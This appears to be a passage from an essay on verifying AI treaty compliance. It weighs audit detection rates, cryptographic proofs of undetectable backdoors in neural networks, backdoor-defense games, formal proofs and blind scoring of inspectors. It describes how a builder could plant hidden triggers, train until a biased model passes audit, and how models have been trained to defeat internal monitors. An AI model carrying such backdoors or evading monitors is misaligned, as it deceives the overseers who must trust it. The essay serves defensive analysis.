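Let *π* be the chance, before an audit, that the builder is cheating. Let *d* be the audit's detection rate, the share of cheating builders it catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of honest builders it wrongly flags. After a clean audit, the chance that the builder is cheating is

*P* = *π*(1 − *d*) / (*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose *π* is 10% and *f* is 5%. Of 1,000 such builders, 100 cheat and 900 are honest. An audit with a detection rate of 87% clears 13 of the cheaters and 855 of the honest builders, so 1.5% of the builders it clears are cheating. The table shows how this percentage changes with the detection rate.

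| Detection rate | Chance of cheating after a clean audit | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 22.2% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 87% | 1.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

At a detection rate of 22.2%, a clean audit barely changes an official's suspicion, while an alarm triples it. Inspectors can also use an alarm to decide where to look next and run further tests to confirm or dismiss it, but a clean result gives them no such lead.

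The rates of 22.2% and 87% come from AuditBench and are only illustrative. AuditBench's success measure doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so the 5% is an assumption. It may be too low, since the auditors in the sandbagging game initially suspected all three innocent models. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, an alarm from even the audit that catches 87% of cheats would raise the chance of cheating only from 10% to 16%.

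A state that knows the method could also lower the detection rate by training and testing versions of its model until one with the violation passes. If it got the rate down to 5%, the audit would flag cheating and honest builders equally often, so its result couldn't help distinguish them. Below 5%, a clean audit would be very slight evidence of cheating.

Repeating a weak audit helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of detecting what the others missed. If their errors were independent, ten clean audits with a detection rate of 22.2% each would lower the chance of cheating to about 1.5%, as much as one clean audit with a rate of 87%. But if a builder has hidden the bias where the method cannot detect it, every audit will miss it for the same reason.

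### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

Cryptography may help a builder deceive inspectors more reliably than practice would. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can give certain models backdoors that no feasible test will detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that slightly alters their details, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves them. In the port example, a favored bidder would learn which digits to put at the end of its price.

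The theorem gives "undetectable" an exact meaning. Let *T* be any test that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The test outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The difference

|Pr[*T*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*T*(honest model) = 1]|

must be negligible, shrinking faster than any fixed power as the size of the problem grows. Given enough size, every practical test does practically no better than guessing.

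For inspectors with black-box access, the result covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Even an inspector who could query both the original model and the backdoored one could not find an input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help anyone create new ones. The result does not show that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

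For inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for only two simple kinds of model:

- **Models trained on random Fourier features.** These apply a set of random wave functions to the input and learn only how to combine the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. It is hard if certain problems about high-dimensional grids, known as lattice problems, are hard in the worst case.
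- **Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units.** The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

In both cases the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a large class of networks with many layers and strengthens it, so that the backdoors stay hidden even from a test with unlimited computing power. If the network's first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, no test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage larger than √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret can find two very different inputs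 that produce almost identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can do so in polynomial time.

The new theorem applies only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Today's language models are not built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that covers some language models, but call its constructions far from practical. Even the honest models in that result must contain deliberately scrambled programs, so inspectors could object to the design itself.

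For a model that these theorems cover, the detection rate in the Bayes formula is practically equal to the false-alarm rate, whatever method the inspectors use, so a clean audit leaves a 10% suspicion at 10%. Nobody has shown that a builder could plant such an undetectable backdoor in a frontier language model. However, no general proof is known that white-box inspection would expose every backdoor, and the cryptography might improve while a treaty is in force.

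The experimental evidence is mixed. Researchers have trained models to defeat some internal monitors, but *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) still found a faint trace by searching all layers.

### When a defender can win

The theorems leave more hope for inspectors who can watch a model in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

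1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from an agreed class, along with the distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

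The defender has the full description of the function, as a white-box inspector would. The defender can win the game because the last step provides an input, so the defender has to judge one suspicious request instead of searching for an unknown trigger.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(*V* · *ε*))

where Θ hides a constant factor and *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A class with a large *V* is very flexible, which gives the attacker more room to hide.

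The formula implies that a rarer backdoor is easier to catch once its trigger arrives. Suppose the inputs are strings of twelve letters and the backdoor changes the model's answer on only one of them. Then *ε* is about one in 95 quadrillion, and *V* · *ε* is tiny even if *V* is a trillion. The defender can learn a replacement function from a random sample of the model's answers, which will almost certainly not include the trigger, and repeat this with new samples. If most of the replacements give a different answer from the model on a suspicious input, that input is probably a trigger.

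Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have an even faster defense when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only checks whether an input needed unusually many questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

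No efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, a broad family of programs, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled. Under these assumptions, even a defender who could see the trigger and the full program could do little better than guess.

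Looking for unusual internal activity can also miss a backdoor that uses no cryptography. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input. In the backdoored formula, every part receives each of its possible inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger puts no single part into a rare state, but rewriting the formula would expose the rare combination. This supports Nanda's worry about how ordinary parts of a model might combine.

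The game's rules require a randomly chosen trigger, and Christiano and colleagues note that without this rule the attacker could too easily hide a backdoor. A state cheating on a treaty would choose its own trigger, so their guarantees would not protect the foreign ministry. Their results still give another reason to monitor the deployed system as well as inspect the model.

### How far formal proof has reached

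If inspectors could prove that a model obeys the norm, they would not have to estimate a detection rate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn an explanation of a model's internals into such a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,000 weights.

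They proved statements of the form

E[score] ≥ *b*

where E is the average over all possible inputs and *b* is a guaranteed minimum. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The aim was to find shorter proofs that would still be possible for larger models, where nobody can check every input.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
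|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three main pathways separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a more detailed explanation of each pathway | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding how the models worked made proofs of their accuracy much shorter, but each reduction in length weakened the guarantee. The models were right 99.9% of the time, but the shorter proofs could not establish accuracy that high. Explanations that matched the models' workings more closely gave better guarantees, so a proof's length and strength are a useful measure of how well researchers understand a model.

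The main obstacle was the small parts that the explanation did not cover. Their effects mostly stayed small in use, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, and the assumed error grows as it passes through the model. If each of 80 layers could magnify an error by 10%, the error could grow about 2,000-fold.

A guarantee of average accuracy would also be too weak to rule out a hidden trigger. A proven accuracy of 99.92% on 16.8 million inputs allows about 13,000 wrong answers, and one is enough for a backdoor. Inspectors would also have to write the norm as a precise score before they could prove anything about it. That is simple for finding the largest of four numbers but much harder for reading a treaty fairly.

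Later work has reached larger models by proving less about them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups to the compact-proof method and notes that researchers can use the method to assess any causal explanation of a model. *BlockCert* (2025) produced partial certificates for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. It measured the errors of its simplified blocks on test prompts and explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. It depends on verification software that is still limited for state-of-the-art models but is improving quickly.

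*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why free text is difficult to verify. A verifier that can only question the model may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. Proof becomes practical only if a compact set of rules describes the permitted inputs. Another approach, limiting how quickly a model's outputs can change as its inputs change, tends to reduce accuracy while giving guarantees too weak to justify the loss.

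A treaty could create a standard form for the most sensitive decisions, so that inspectors could test every possible input. For example, a form for comparing two port bids might have ten fields with ten permitted values each, which allows ten billion combinations. A widely used model might answer that many requests in ten days. If the builder fixed the model's random choices, a clean result would prove that swapping the countries never changes the ranking on that form. The proof would not cover attached documents, where the builder could put the trigger.

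### Adequate detection

Arms control has never required proof of compliance. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, he told senators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of procedures would still be adequate.

States have demanded more certainty when a hidden violation could do them more harm. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A norm against favoritism could fall anywhere between these cases. States might tolerate a slightly unfair answer about trade, but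 they would not tolerate a model deliberately overlooking a flaw in the code that runs a power grid.

Inspection can also deter cheating without catching most of it. Suppose the builder gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With a detection rate of 22.2%, deterring the builder would require its loss if caught to be more than 3.5 times its gain if undetected. Excluding its models from every member state's public contracts might be enough to deter it from rigging one port decision, but probably not if it expected a lasting military advantage.

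The deterrence argument holds despite the theorems as long as nobody can build the backdoors they describe into a practical language model. If a builder could, inspectors would flag it no more often than an honest builder, so the threat of punishment after a failed inspection would give it no reason to stay honest. Deterrence also depends on a detection rate that both sides believe, and AuditBench cannot provide one.

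### Scoring inspectors on secretly planted violations

A treaty body could measure the rates itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for exercises in which people look for ways to evade a verification regime. The referee who plants biases to compare tools could also leave some copies of the model unaltered, then give inspectors all the copies without revealing which are which. A hospital could test radiologists the same way by mixing scans with known tumors into their usual work.

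Suppose the inspectors find 87 of 100 planted biases. The true detection rate for biases of that kind is then probably between 79% and 92%. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of cheating after a clean audit would be between 0.9% and 2.4%. Testing the unaltered copies would provide an estimate of the missing false-alarm rate. If inspectors tested 59 clean copies and raised no alarms, the treaty body could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. These copies would have to come from a model that all parties accepted as clean, since a copy of the builder's own model might already contain a bias.

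The inspectors' score would depend on who planted the biases. A referee who used only simple fine-tuning would make the inspectors look more capable than they are. The treaty body could instead hire engineers from several rival states and pay them for each planted bias that the inspectors missed. It would also have to keep changing the biases, or inspectors would learn to recognize the referee's style.

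Blind scoring is still informative despite the theorems, because if the referee could plant an undetectable backdoor in a realistic model, the inspectors would miss it and their score would fall. But the referee can plant only backdoors that its own engineers know how to build. If a state had a secret technique, inspectors would detect its backdoors at a lower rate than the published one, and no exercise could measure how much lower.

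### Changing and withholding methods

Inspectors can keep whole methods secret as well as individual tests. Suppose they have ten methods and the builder has learned to evade eight. If they choose one at random, there is a 20% chance that it still works. If they choose three, the chance that at least one works rises to 53%. Adding new methods regularly would force the builder to hide an old violation from tools that did not exist when it trained the model.

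If inspectors keep their method secret, an accused state could claim that they invented it to produce the result they wanted. Inspectors could avoid this by giving every party a hash of the method before the inspection and publishing the method afterward, but then they could use each method in secret only once.

Varying the inspection methods doesn't help detect the backdoors described in the theorems. The proofs cover every polynomial-time test, including those not yet invented, so the builder doesn't need to know which one the inspectors will use. Variation still helps against ordinary hiding, which may defeat one method and not another.

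Withholding information from the builder also helps inspectors who try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to a classifier's input can neutralize a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. But a builder that knows the noise in advance can design a trigger that withstands it. A foreign ministry could similarly paraphrase documents and replace company names with codes before the model sees them. This would destroy a trigger made of twelve random letters, but probably not a meaningful one such as the subject of port security.

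Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender with only black-box access to a model can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method works only if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. No one has identified such a pattern in fair rankings of port bids, so the result supports the general approach more than its present use in a treaty.

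Further training on fair port bids is a less reliable remedy, because the 2022 paper shows that its black-box backdoors can survive such training. The paper leaves open how far its white-box backdoors could survive it.

### Training records, random numbers and whistleblowers

The white-box theorems assume that the builder controls the random numbers used in training. In the deep-network version, Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the trainer generates the random numbers for the first layer. The training data and weight updates follow the honest procedure exactly. An inspector could therefore read every file and recompute every step without finding anything wrong.

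The record therefore also needs random numbers that the builder can't choose. Such numbers already help against forged training histories. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several parties generate them together. Each state in a treaty could commit to a secret number and reveal it once all the others had committed. A program would combine the numbers to set the model's starting weights, which would be random if even one state had chosen its number honestly.

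Generating the random numbers jointly is the strongest technical reply, because the white-box constructions depend on the builder controlling them. It works best when the builder only carries out an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the problem is considerably harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, as a frontier developer does. A developer that designs the network, chooses the data and writes the training code has other places to hide a preference. Joint random numbers would not prevent it from using biased data, and it could still add a backdoor after training unless inspectors also checked that the deployed weights matched the training record.

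In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process might likewise expose a trigger in a real model, even if the finished weights hide it, which is another reason to value the training record. But they were thinking of a model that becomes deceptive by accident. A state that planted the trigger on purpose would try to keep the step that reveals it out of the record.

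People who know about that step can still report it, because the theorems limit only what inspectors can learn by testing a model. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, legal protection and secure channels for such reports. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three informants revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. The company paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

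Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government hiding a violation could block its staff's phones and messages. If ten people know about a backdoor and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40%. Combined with a clean audit that has a detection rate of 22.2%, the absence of any report would lower the chance of cheating from 8.3% to 5.2%, assuming no one makes false reports. A careful state would tell fewer people. If only three knew, the chance of a report would fall to 14%, and inspectors would learn very little from the staff's silence.
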